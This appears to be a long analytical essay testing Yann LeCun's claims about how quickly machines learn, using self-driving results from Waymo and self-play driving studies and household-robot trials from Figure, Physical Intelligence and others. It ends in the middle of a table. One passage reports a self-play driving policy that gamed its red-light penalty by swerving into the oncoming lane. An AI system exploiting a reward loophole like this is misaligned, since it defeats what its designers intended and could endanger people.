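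Waymo's mileage at the start of its driverless service is a better guide. By October 2018 it had driven about 10 million miles on public roads, mostly with safety drivers, and had just put its first driverless fleet into use. At 30 miles an hour, that is around 330,000 hours, nearly 100 times the roughly 3,500 hours that someone driving 200 miles a week would spend at the wheel in ten years. That total fits LeCun's estimate of hundreds of thousands of hours. But it is only a rough measure, because engineers wrote many of the driving rules by hand at the time, and Waymo was trying to make a safe car and had no reason to minimize the data it used.

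### Karpathy's case that self-driving is unfinished

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving AI team until 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that self-driving was nowhere near done. He recalled a Waymo ride about ten years earlier that had gone perfectly. He said the years since had been spent on a "march of nines," in which each step, from 90% reliability to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work.

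Karpathy also said there were still very few driverless cars, probably because they weren't yet economical. He thought the empty driver's seat was misleading, because people in remote centers were helping the cars and companies had partly just moved the driver out of sight.

The number of cars has grown since then. Waymo's recalls covered about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 and 4,488 the following November, and Tesla has removed the human monitors from many of its taxis. It is less clear whether the business is profitable, because Waymo's cars drive many of their miles in California without passengers.

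Karpathy's point about remote help has held up better. According to Hubbard's figures, Waymo's cars in California stopped for help 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Many of those stops may have been trivial, but the rate didn't fall. Collisions, including minor ones, fell from 291 to 201, even though the cars drove 18% more miles.

### From level 4 to level 5

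A level-4 service can avoid difficult situations. After the floods, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), and after the construction-zone incidents it left the freeways. These precautions are sensible, but they mean Waymo's safety record comes from conditions the company has chosen. Nobody can use that record to predict how the cars would do on a mountain road in snow, which a level-5 car would have to handle.

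Waymo is adding cities faster than it used to. It was in 10 markets by early 2026 and 15 by November, which means that much of what its software learns in one city must carry over to the next. Waymo still maps and tests in each city before it takes passengers there, so its expansion isn't an example of success on the first attempt.

LeCun was therefore right in July 2026 that no level-5 car existed, and nothing in Waymo's history suggests that a car can learn as quickly as a teenager. But his older complaint that there are no reliable self-driving cars no longer holds for city streets, where Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than the average human driver. That record also meets part of Brooks's challenge for a machine to drive at least as well as a person, although people can also drive on freeways.

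## Driving programs trained on thirty minutes to thirty hours of human driving

Some academic researchers, unlike Waymo, have tried to find out how little human driving a program needs to learn from. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated driver with thirty minutes of human driving, a fortieth of LeCun's twenty hours. But the program also practised in simulation for the equivalent of 63 years.

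### Imitation first, then self-play

Most of that practice was self-play, which is training in a simulation where copies of the same policy act as the other road users. The copies drive almost at random at first and improve as the policy does. Self-play has produced programs that beat the best human players at chess and Go.

Unlike chess players, road users have to cooperate, and more than one convention can work. Traffic flows equally well whether everyone keeps left or everyone keeps right. A policy rewarded only for arriving safely may learn habits that work with copies of itself but not with people. Cornelisse and colleagues warn that it could even learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

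Their remedy, which they call "spiced self-play", has two stages. In the first, a neural network learns to imitate human driving from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of nine-second traffic scenes. The researchers use only the path of Waymo's own car in each scene, driven by an expert human. Two hundred scenes make thirty minutes of driving. The network learns to give a high probability to whatever the human did next.

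After training on thirty minutes of data, the imitator reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road in only 37% of test scenes. The researchers then froze it and used it as an "anchor" for the second stage.

In that stage, a new policy starts from nothing and learns by self-play. It earns +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. Training adjusts the policy's parameters, θ, to make the following loss as small as possible:

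$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \rho_{\pi_\theta}} \left[ D_{\text{KL}}\left( \tau(\cdot \mid o) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o) \right) \right]$$

The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning. It uses PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard method that makes actions more likely if they earned more reward than expected and changes the policy only a little at a time. The second term is the penalty for straying from human driving. In it, *o* is what the driver observes, τ is the frozen imitator and π is the policy in training. *D*<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities for each action differ from the imitator's. 𝔼 means an average over the situations the policy itself gets into, and λ, set to 0.075, sets the weight of the penalty. Setting λ to zero would leave pure self-play.

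Suppose the imitator would brake at a certain junction with probability 0.9 and keep going with probability 0.1. A policy with the same probabilities has a divergence of zero. If the policy brakes half the time, the divergence is about 0.37, and if it brakes a tenth of the time, the divergence is about 1.76. The policy can still act differently from the imitator where that earns enough reward, which is how it becomes a much better driver than the imitator.

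*SPACeR* (2025) had already anchored self-play to human driving, but it used a large imitation model trained on all 500,000 of Waymo's training scenes. *TerraZero* (2026), which uses no demonstrations, criticizes an earlier form of the penalty for tying the policy to recorded behavior and keeping self-play from exploring freely.

### Results by amount of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues tested their policies on 10,000 scenes held out from training. Each policy drove one car while all other road users followed their recorded paths. A collision counted as the policy's fault if its car was moving toward a road user in front of it. For comparison, they trained SMART, a leading imitation program, on the same amounts of data. They also tested a version of SMART trained on the full dataset of 52 days of driving.

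| Human driving used | At-fault collisions, imitation alone | At-fault collisions, self-play | Leaving the road, self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 25.0% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 12.5% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 6.9% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 3.3% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| 52 days | 1.6% | – | – |

Adding thirty minutes of human driving to self-play training cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds. The resulting collision rate was less than half that of a program trained by imitation on 2,500 times as much human driving. Using more than thirty minutes made no difference beyond the margin of error. Imitation alone did badly with the same thirty minutes, so the scenes weren't so alike that any method could learn them from a small sample.

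The gain looks smaller when every kind of failure counts. The policy trained with thirty minutes of human data reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road in 96.8% of scenes, compared with 96.7% for pure self-play. It collided less often than the self-play policy but left the road more often. With only ten minutes of human data, the success rate fell to 94.1%, lower than with no human data at all.

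Human data did make the collisions much milder. Pure self-play caused 213 at-fault collisions in the 10,000 scenes, and in about 50 of them (23.3%) the impact changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles an hour. The anchored policy caused 62 collisions, and only about one was that severe.

The anchored policy also took longer to finish its trips, averaging 6.4 seconds compared with 3.8 for the policy trained by pure self-play, which rushed because PPO discounts rewards that arrive later. The anchored policy kept longer distances from other cars and gave way more often at junctions.

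These results partly support LeCun's complaint that imitation "doesn't actually quite work". A program that imitates human driving and drifts slightly off course soon reaches situations that the human driver never got into, so it has no example of how to recover. Programs trained by self-play make many kinds of mistakes early in training and learn to recover from them.

### A collision every twenty-odd minutes

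Each scene lasts only nine seconds, so at a rate of 0.6 or 0.7% per scene, the policy would cause a collision every 21 to 25 minutes. The true interval may be shorter, because the policy usually reached its destination before the nine seconds were up. Its average trip took 6.4 seconds, which gives a collision every 15 to 18 minutes.

American sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds drive for more than 2,300 hours per police-reported crash. The policy had one serious crash in at most 25 hours of simulated driving, leaving out light contacts, which teenagers would not report. One crash is too few for a reliable rate, but the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of nearly a hundred for the policy to match a newly licensed teenager.

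The policy did worse in difficult traffic. Many of the 10,000 scenes involved no interaction, so the researchers picked the 200 in which the car's path crossed others' most often. The best policies caused collisions in 2.1 to 2.8% of these, or one every five to seven minutes. The thirty-minute policy reached its destination without a failure far more often than imitation trained on 52 days, but its collision rate was practically the same (2.6% versus 2.7%). That collision rate doesn't support Cornelisse and colleagues' claim that their advantage over other methods holds in these scenes.

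The recorded road users can't react to the policy's car. They may drive into it when a real driver would have braked, which makes the test too hard in some scenes. The test also leaves out much of what makes driving difficult, since nobody responds to the car by hesitating, waving it through or speeding up to close a gap. Running a red light doesn't affect the reward or count as a failure.

The program receives a list of numbers giving the position, size and speed of up to 31 nearby road users and the positions of lane markings and road edges. It doesn't have to work these out from camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) addresses this limitation by training a "teacher" policy on positions, then using it to train a second policy that works from camera images. Cornelisse and colleagues did not test their program in a real car, and they say how it would perform on the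 road is an open question.

The thirty-minute figure also doesn't count all the human data. The simulated streets, and every road user's starting point and destination, came from as many as 50,000 recorded scenes, which cover 125 hours of traffic. The policy's training didn't include how people drove between those points, but it did depend on having a variety of scenes. When trained in only ten scenes, the policy caused collisions in 14% of test scenes instead of 0.7%.

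### GIGAFLOW and driving without human examples

GIGAFLOW, a simulator from Apple, uses no human driving data. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used it to train a driving program on about a billion miles of simulated driving, or 9,500 years at the wheel. Training took less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors and cost less than $8,000, based on the researchers' estimate of under $5 per million kilometers.

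Without human examples, the researchers had to put more of their own knowledge into the reward, which included terms for keeping to the lane, obeying red lights and stop signs, and avoiding sudden acceleration. They varied the weight of each term at random, so the policy practised among cautious drivers, drivers who ran red lights and a few who drove against the traffic.

The policy beat the best specialized programs on three outside driving benchmarks. One, Waymax, uses scenes recorded by Waymo, with simulated drivers that react to the policy's car. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged only five of the collisions both avoidable and the policy's fault. In GIGAFLOW's own simulator, it averaged more than 1.8 million miles between incidents, while American drivers average about 515,000 miles per police-reported crash. But all the other cars in that test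 used the same policy, with settings that put safety first. Real traffic is less predictable, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say nobody can make claims about the policy's driving on real roads until it has been transferred to them.

It learned slowly even by the standards of machines. In one exercise, an accident blocked all but one lane of a highway and the cars had to merge. They still couldn't do this reliably after about 2 million miles of practice, but they could after 56 million.

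Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar approach on a detailed map of Tartu in Estonia, where they hope to put a policy into a real car. Their policies scored about 30 out of 100 on one of the benchmarks where GIGAFLOW scored 93. The policies had far less practice, 57 years for one and 630 for the other, and their networks were a tenth of the size. They had also never seen the benchmark's maps, whereas GIGAFLOW had trained on altered versions of them, so its score is not clear evidence that it can succeed in a new place on the first attempt.

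One of their policies also exploited a loophole in the penalty for running red lights. The simulator penalized cars for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the policy sometimes swerved into the oncoming lane to get around it and drove through the light. A teenager told to stop at red lights would know that this wasn't what the instructor meant. Human examples could discourage such tricks without anyone having to foresee them, which is a reason to prefer a small amount of human data to a more elaborate reward.

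### A model car that practised in the real world

*FastRLAP* (Stachowicz, Bhorkar and colleagues, 2023) taught a radio-controlled car, a tenth the size of a real one, to race around indoor and outdoor courses using its camera. The car usually needed less than 20 minutes of practice on the task itself, though some courses took 30 to 40.

The car used a network that had already learned to pick out useful features, such as obstacles and free space, from recordings of people slowly driving a different robot outdoors. A person then drove the car once around the new course at low speed. After that the car practised alone, with a reward for moving quickly toward the next checkpoint and penalties for crashing or getting stuck. Whenever it crashed or got stuck, a simple program backed it up at a random angle and it tried again.

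On one tight indoor course, the car's best lap took 10.9 seconds. A person steering by its camera took 11.1 seconds, but an expert watching the car from outside took 7.3. Without the earlier training on the other robot's recordings, the car's best lap was 12.7 seconds and its first complete lap took twice as long.

FastRLAP meets LeCun's time limit easily, but on a much simpler task. The toy car had no traffic to deal with, its indoor speed limit was about eight miles an hour, and it had to practise again on each new course. It also collided between 82 and 135 times during each indoor training run, so a full-sized car couldn't learn this way on a public road.

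### Whether simulated driving counts as practice

If the question is how much real driving a company must record, simulated driving doesn't count. It is cheap and nobody gets hurt. Cornelisse and colleagues simulated all 63 years of driving (20 billion steps of a tenth of a second each) in 15 hours on a single consumer graphics card.

One can also argue for leaving a program's imagined driving out of a comparison with teenagers. Dawid and LeCun point out that people rehearse too. Nobody adds the time a learner spends picturing a difficult junction to her twenty hours of practice. The same reasoning would apply to practice inside a learned world model.

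The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes disagrees. His example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing 40 million games against itself. If it had needed only 100 games with a real simulator to learn the rules and could have played the other 39,999,900 "in its head", he would find that interesting, but would still regard 40 million as an important fact about how AlphaZero learns. He adds that people who play chess in their heads or relive a memory stop paying attention to their surroundings, so human rehearsal replaces other experience instead of adding to it.

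The arithmetic supports Byrnes. Sixty-three years is about 555,000 hours, but a seventeen-year-old who has been awake for 16 hours a day has lived through only about 100,000 waking hours. She couldn't have rehearsed that much driving unless her brain ran simulations many times faster than real life without her noticing. Another participant in the same discussion thinks this may happen, but Byrnes finds it implausible.

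A teenager also has to imagine driving situations from what she has seen and felt, and she may get something like a skid wrong. The self-play policy practiced in a simulator where programmers had already specified how cars move and what counts as a collision, so its practice was accurate from the first day, at least by the simulator's rules.

The self-play policy took nearly 28,000 times the twenty hours of practice that LeCun says a teenager needs, and it still causes a collision every twenty-odd minutes. Spiced self-play is good evidence that driving programs don't need enormous collections of human driving, but it doesn't show that a machine can learn to drive as quickly as a teenager.

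## Loading a dishwasher

LeCun's ten-year-old is mainly an example of succeeding on the first try, so it matters how much of the task is new to her when someone first asks her to load a dishwasher.

### What the chore requires

A robot loading a dishwasher first has to find the dishes among napkins, leftovers and other things that don't belong in the machine. Drinking glasses are hard to pick out in a camera image because mostly what's behind them shows through. Picking the dishes up is harder. When bowls are nested, the robot has to lift the top one without dragging the rest along. A wet plate needs a firm grip and a wine glass needs a gentle one, but vision gives little information about how hard the fingers are pressing. People tighten their grip when they feel an object start to slip.

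Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, describes several difficulties in *Helix Loads the Dishwasher*. The racks leave only centimeters of room for error, and a robot often has to turn an item over or pass it from one hand to the other before placing it. Packing also takes planning, since a large pan in the wrong place blocks the spray or leaves no room for the plates. The door and racks are heavy moving parts. If a plate misses its slot and leans on its neighbor, the robot has to notice before it pushes the rack in.

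A ten-year-old who has never loaded a dishwasher can already do most of the task. She has handled cups, opened drawers and caught slipping things for years, and she recognizes a dirty fork in any kitchen. She may not know the packing rules, such as which way the plates face and that cups go upside down, but an adult can explain those in a minute, and a child who has helped empty the machine has already seen where everything goes. A robot has to learn both the movements and the packing rules from its training.

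### Figure's Helix 02 demonstration

On 27 January 2026, Figure released a video of a humanoid robot doing the whole chore (Ngo, 2026, *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*). The robot walks to a dishwasher, unloads it, carries the dishes across a full-sized kitchen, stacks them in cabinets, then reloads the machine and starts it. It performs 61 actions in four minutes. With its hands full, it closes a drawer with its hip and lifts the dishwasher door with its foot. Figure states in *Introducing Helix 02* that nobody controlled the robot or stepped in during the run.

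Helix 02, the program in control, has three levels that run at different speeds:

- System 2 is the slowest. It takes in the scene and an instruction such as "Carry the bowls to the counter", and outputs a set of numbers that encodes what to do next.
- System 1 turns those numbers into target positions for every joint, 200 times a second. It also uses cameras in the head and palms, touch sensors in the fingertips, and measurements of the robot's own posture.
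- System 0 drives the motors toward those targets 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced.

The division exists because large networks are slow. In the first Helix, which controlled only the upper body, System 2 had seven billion parameters and ran seven to nine times a second, according to Figure's *Helix*. That is fast enough to choose the next bowl but too slow to catch one that is slipping. System 1 had 80 million parameters and could react in time, but it relied on System 2 for general knowledge of objects, which came from training on internet images and text.

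Touch and the palm cameras matter most when the hand hides what it is holding. Figure says each fingertip can detect a force of three grams, enough to feel a paperclip.

Figure trained System 0 on more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement, converted to fit the robot's joints. The network practiced reproducing these movements in more than 200,000 parallel simulations. Figure randomly varied the simulated conditions so that the real robot's conditions would be one more variation. The finished network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

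Those 1,000 hours taught the robot to move and balance, not to load a dishwasher. Figure doesn't say how much data the upper levels needed for the chore. The first Helix learned from about 500 hours of teleoperation, in which people controlled the robots remotely while a computer recorded the movements. Figure wrote in an earlier post on loading a dishwasher that the model that folded towels could learn this task with "just new data". *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy*, published a little over a month after the kitchen video, also attributes the new skill to added data. So Figure trained its robots for each chore before showing it, and the kitchen video shows how well the robot performs after training, not on its first attempt.

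Figure's video is also incomplete evidence of final performance. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that Figure gave no error rate or number of attempts, and that it is unclear how the robot would cope with a different kitchen layout. The dishes were also plastic and could survive a hard squeeze or a short drop. The video therefore barely tests the handling of fragile items, which Figure counts among the main difficulties.

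### How an instruction becomes a movement

Helix is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot movements. The American company Physical Intelligence has another such model, π0.5, which is easier to follow because it writes out its next step in words. It controls two-armed robots on wheels that tidy kitchens and bedrooms, though they put dishes in the sink rather than in a dishwasher.

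Suppose someone tells the robot to put away the dishes. The model takes in images from four cameras and the positions of the robot's joints, and writes a subtask such as "pick up the plate". It then uses that subtask to produce one second of movement, which Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes as a "chunk" of 50 steps. Each step contains target positions for the arms, grippers and torso, and a speed for the wheels. Once the plate is in the gripper, the images have changed, and the model can write a new subtask, such as "put the plate in the sink".

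Black, Brown and colleagues, in *π0.5*, the technical paper on the model, express the two stages as a product of probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(a, \hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell) = \pi_\theta(\hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell)\;\pi_\theta(a \mid o, \hat{\ell})$$

Here *o* is the camera and joint sensor readings, ℓ is the person's instruction, ℓ̂ is the subtask and *a* is the movement. The first factor determines the subtask and the second determines the movement. The second factor does not include ℓ, so a badly chosen subtask leads to the wrong movement even if the instruction was clear.

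π0.5 produces movements with a method called flow matching rather than by averaging the demonstrations. If half the demonstrators reached around a glass on the left and half on the right, the average path would go through the glass. During training, the software blends a recorded movement with random noise, and the network learns to predict the noise minus the movement. When the robot is working, the model starts from pure noise and subtracts the predicted difference in ten small steps.

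If, to use invented numbers, the recorded movement for a single joint is 10 degrees and the noise is −30, the noise minus the movement is −40. Subtracting a tenth of that difference ten times takes the joint from −30 to 10. Another random start may lead around the other side of the glass, but it should rarely lead through the middle.

### What π0.5 learned from

The most relevant training data were about 400 hours of wheeled robots doing household tasks in about 100 homes. They were a small part of the whole. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from elsewhere:

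- robot arms fixed in place in a wider range of homes
- many kinds of robot doing tasks in laboratories, from folding shirts to grinding coffee beans
- robot recordings that people had labeled with the subtask at each moment
- pictures from the web, with captions, questions and answers, or the locations of objects

The second phase focused on household work and used only successful recordings that weren't too long. In this phase, people also told the robot what to do step by step, and the model learned to choose similar subtasks itself.

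The indirect data helped a lot. When Physical Intelligence asked the robot to move kinds of objects that were missing from its robot training data, it succeeded 94% of the time. The success rate was 74% without the web data in training, and 31% without the data from fixed arms in other homes. The robot learned much of what it used in one task from other tasks, other machines and pictures, which is closer to how the child learns than training on a single chore would be. The company still says that π0.5 "often makes mistakes", both in choosing subtasks and in moving.

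### Other robots that handle dishes

Sunday, which is developing a home robot called Memo, showed a harder version of the chore two months before Figure's demonstration. In Sunday's *ACT-1* (2025), Memo clears wine glasses, ceramic plates and metal cutlery from a table, tips out the food waste, loads the dishwasher and operates it. The run includes 68 interactions with 21 objects. The training data came from people wearing gloves that matched the shape and sensors of the robot's hands, so Sunday needed no teleoperation.

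Sunday also took Memo to rented homes new to the robot and gave it a 3D map of each. Sunday reports that Memo picked up utensils and carried plates to the dishwasher, but doesn't say whether it finished loading. Like Figure, Sunday gives no success rate for the chore.

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, do report success rates. They took five vision-language-action models and fine-tuned each one, meaning that they trained it further, on the same 100 demonstrations of a task. They then ran 25 trials per model and task. These are the tasks closest to handling dishes:

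| Task | Robot | GR00T N1.7 | π0.5 | MolmoAct2 | G0.5 | LingBot-VLA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls | Small single arm | 96% | 92% | 84% | 36% | 40% |
| Put a mug on a coaster | Larger single arm | 12% | 100% | 56% | 0% | 48% |
| Stack cups | Two arms | 0% | 72% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Clean the table | Two arms | 24% | 100% | 4% | 72% | 12% |
| Put a plate in a rack | Humanoid | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

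π0.5 cleaned the table every time, yet on the humanoid it made the least progress of the five toward getting the plate into the rack. The rack may not be the main problem. Every model also failed every trial of the other four humanoid tasks, which included carrying a box and folding a towel.

These zeros don't discredit Figure's video, because its robot has different hands, sensors and control software, and an unknown amount of training on the chore. But they make it unlikely that any good general model could do the same on any humanoid after 100 demonstrations. Those demonstrations also came from the same robot at the same site as the trials, which is far more help than the child in LeCun's example gets.

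Twenty-five trials also give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. At 95% confidence, a model that fails all 25 could still have a true success rate of up to about 11%, and one that succeeds in all 25 could have a rate as low as about 89%.

### How to read a demonstration video

One filmed success proves that the task is possible for that robot. Its motors are strong enough, its fingers are precise enough, and its policy can get through the whole job at least once. It doesn't tell us how often the robot succeeds, especially if the company chose the best take. For a robot that succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

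$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A robot that fails nine times out of ten has a 90% chance of at least one success in 22 attempts. At four minutes each, those attempts take 88 minutes, plus the time to reset the kitchen.

A long run is better evidence of reliability than a short one. If each of Helix 02's 61 actions succeeds independently with probability *r* and the robot can't repair its mistakes, the chance of a complete run is *r*<sup>61</sup>. At 90% per action, about one run in 600 would succeed, and few companies would film that many. The individual actions were therefore probably well over 90% reliable in that kitchen, or the robot repaired many of its own slips. But even at 99% per action, only 54% of runs would succeed, and a family that ran the dishwasher daily would see a failure almost every other day. For 94% of runs to succeed, each action would have to be 99.9% reliable.

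Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) argues that demonstrations are a poor measure of progress because each has its own objects, preparation and rules about human help. It asks companies to state how well the robot performs, over what range of homes and objects, and how much extra data or adjustment each new place requires. Sunday's own figures in this format are for folding laundry, where its team graded 99.1% of 785 attempts as successful.

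The third item, which Sunday calls adaptation cost, matters most in the comparison with the ten-year-old. She needs one request and perhaps a minute of explanation. A robot could match that by loading a dishwasher in a new kitchen after training on dishwashers elsewhere, or by loading one after training only on other chores. LeCun's phrase "the first time we ask" covers both, but the second is closer to a child who has never done the job. It would be fair to let the robot learn beforehand from videos of people loading dishwashers, since the child has probably watched her parents do it, but teleoperated demonstrations of the chore would count as practice.

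A proper test would take place in many kitchens, with breakable dishes, and count how many first attempts end with a well-loaded machine running. It would also record breakages, time taken and each time a person helped. Showing 99% reliability would take about 300 runs in a row without a failure. Ten-year-olds should take the same test, and the testers should note how often each child had done or watched the chore before. Children also drop plates and load bowls the wrong way up, so without their score we can't tell whether a robot that fails one time in twenty does worse than they do.

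Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test with a much wider range of tasks. Staff at 124 sites made up tasks with whatever objects were at hand, and the researchers tested eight AI systems that had not been trained on those tasks. No system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any of six task categories. The overall success rate was 30.7% on the tasks that staff rated easiest and 0.4% on those they rated hardest.

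## Household chores in homes the robot has never seen

Nguyen and colleagues tested robots on tasks the robots had never trained on, and most attempts failed. It is easier for a robot to do a chore it has trained on in a home it has never seen, and this matters almost as much to a buyer. Figure hadn't tried this with Helix 02, which it trained on recordings from the places where the robot would work.

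Figure tested the next version, Helix 2.5, in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, where its humanoid robot tried to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. The robot completed 56% of its trials. The company published the results on 17 September 2026 as *Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization*, and its chief executive announced them in posts on X with about four hours of video (Adcock, 2026).

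### How Figure ran the trial

Figure collected no data in the 30 homes. The robot worked with each home's own sofas, beds and folding surfaces, while Figure supplied the toys, towels and bedding. Figure had set these objects aside before the experiments, and an AI model and then human reviewers checked that none appeared in the recordings used to teach the chores. Before each trial, staff scattered toys over the floor and furniture, put down towels without controlling how they were creased, or messed up the bed.

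The robot got no partial credit. If it folded four towels but put only three in the basket, it failed. It also failed if a person had to step in for safety. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), Figure fixed these rules before the trial began and describes the evaluations as blind. 박정환's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean programmers' forum, copies the counts from Figure's chart. The confidence intervals below are calculated from those counts.

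| Chore | Required for success | Time limit | Trials completed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 1 minute per toy | 56 of 140 (40%) | 32–48% |
| Folding towels | Four towels folded, corners within an inch, and in a basket | 3 minutes per towel | 87 of 140 (62%) | 54–70% |
| Making a bed | Two pillows and both duvet corners in the top third of the bed, duvet smooth | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 94 of 140 (67%) | 59–74% |
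| All three | | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 52–61% |

These intervals are a little too narrow because they treat every trial as independent. Figure ran an average of 14 trials in each home, and a cramped bedroom or poor lighting could make several of them fail. Even a correlation of 0.1 between trials in the same home would widen the overall interval to about 49–64%. All the homes were also in one region, so we can't estimate from these counts how the robot would do in very different homes.

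Tidying had the lowest success rate because it gave the robot more chances to fail. If the robot succeeds or fails with each toy independently, a 40% chance of putting away all 14 toys implies about a 94% chance per toy. The same calculation gives about 89% per towel, so the lower success rate for tidying doesn't mean that toys are harder to handle than towels. In a room with 30 toys, the robot would put them all away only about one time in seven.

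The same arithmetic applies to a family that wants several chores done. If each of three chores has an independent 56% chance of success, the chance that the robot completes all of them is

$$0.56^3 \approx 0.18$$

Multiplying the separate success rates for toys, towels and beds gives a 17% chance that the robot would finish all three chores in a day. Someone would therefore come home to at least one unfinished job on more than four days out of five. Failures might cluster in difficult homes, which would make the average chance of finishing all three somewhat higher. For all three chores to succeed nine days out of ten, each would need a success rate of about 97%.

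### What people outside Figure could see

All these numbers come from Figure, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that nobody had peer-reviewed them. The video shows how the robot works, but outsiders can't use it to check the success rate.

A reporter for the Chinese outlet Zhidongxi (智东西) described the video in *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). In one tidying run of about a minute and a half, the robot failed to grasp the last item, changed its angle and tried again. It folded four towels almost without a mistake but took more than five minutes. At that speed, the 87 successful towel trials alone would take over seven hours, so four hours of video can't show every trial.

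The reporter also saw a person hand the robot the basket. Figure counts safety interventions as failures, but this was a different kind of help, which someone in a real household would also have to give.

Figure cautions that general humanoid robotics is not solved, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

### Learning from videos of people

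Before training on the three chores, Helix 2.5 learned from Index, a collection of videos of people working. Contributors film themselves with a phone app or, according to Леви's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, with wearable cameras. They record cooking, laundry and other housework, and jobs in restaurants, factories and offices.

Figure's *Introducing Index* reports more than 16 million uploaded videos and $15 million paid to contributors. Every thousand hours of video covers 373 tasks in 116 places. Staff look for cheating, and software filters out poor recordings, removes near-duplicates, balances the mix of tasks and adds written descriptions.

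To measure how much Index helped, Figure trained a second set of policies with the same design and the same recordings of the three chores, but without Index. These policies completed 35 of 420 trials, or 8.3% (Figure's text gives 9% and its chart gives 8%). They finished tidying in only 7 of 140 trials.

A gap this large can't be luck, and it shows that watching people can prepare a robot for work in new homes. But the comparison is with a program that had no earlier training. Helix 02, like many of its rivals, started from a model already trained on images and text, and the experiment doesn't show whether Index is a better starting point than that.

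Figure also found that Helix 2.5, using half as much chore-specific data, matched the success rate of an earlier Helix 02 policy. The older policy had the advantage of training in the place where Figure tested it.

In a separate experiment, Figure trained four models, each on twice as much of Index as the one before. With each doubling, the models got better at predicting the actions in recordings held back from training. Figure used the models trained on less data to forecast the error of the one trained on the most, before training it. The forecast was off by only 0.54% of the improvement across the whole range. The company calls this a scaling law for transfer from humans to robots. The law covers prediction error rather than finished chores, so we can't use it to estimate how much more data would take tidying from 40% to 90%.

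### New homes but familiar chores

Adcock wrote that the robot was working in the rented homes "without any new training". It had not been trained in those homes, but Figure had already fine-tuned a separate policy for each of the three chores, using recordings made elsewhere. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* also reports that only the homes and the objects were new.

So the trial doesn't test LeCun's claim about what a ten-year-old can do "the first time we ask". The robot was more like a child who makes her bed at home every morning and is then asked to make one at her grandmother's. We'd expect the child to succeed nearly every time, though nobody has put ten-year-olds through Figure's test.

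Index had also exposed the program to a great deal of housework. According to Infobae, Figure says that none of the three chores makes up more than 1.9% of the collection, but the collection is very large. When Figure announced Index, the app was taking in 30 minutes of video every second, or 43,200 hours a day. By comparison, a ten-year-old has been awake for perhaps 50,000 hours. If bed-making were 1.9% of the uploads, one day would bring in about 820 hours of it, before filtering.

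Figure could use its existing method to test the robot on a new chore. It could leave bed-making out of both Index and the later training, teach the robot to handle toys and towels, and then ask it to make a bed in each of the 30 homes.

Some of Figure's peers say the robot can't generalize at all, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). Unless Figure's account of the trial is wrong, the 237 completed trials are evidence that the robot can generalize to new homes. The peers may be right that it can't generalize to new chores, but the trial provides no evidence either way.

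### Earlier results from Physical Intelligence

Another company took robots into homes that weren't in their training data before Figure did. In 2025, Black and colleagues reported that robots running π0.5 could hang up towels and make beds in new homes.

*Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), reports that π0.5 performed nearly as well in new homes as a comparison model that had trained in those homes. A later model, π0.6, folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home.

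This fits Figure's comparison with Helix 02. In both cases, training on enough variety largely made up for the lack of practice on site, but it did not make the robots reliable. A model can do nearly as well as one trained on site and still fail often, if the one trained on site also fails often. Rivière and Denain note that π0.5 frequently needed more than one try.

### Epoch AI's ratings for household tasks

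Rivière and Denain published their review in February 2026, seven months before Figure's trial. They rated six household tasks by what the best robot for each had demonstrated without human control.

| Task | Rating | Main shortcoming |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking simple meals | Early research stage | No robot had attempted a complete pasta dish or salad |
| Watering plants | Significant limits in lab | Robots spilled water, and nobody had shown them with new plants or in new places |
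| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | No robot could do the dishes, put things away and clean the surfaces |
| Taking out the trash | Significant limits in lab | No robot had closed the bag |
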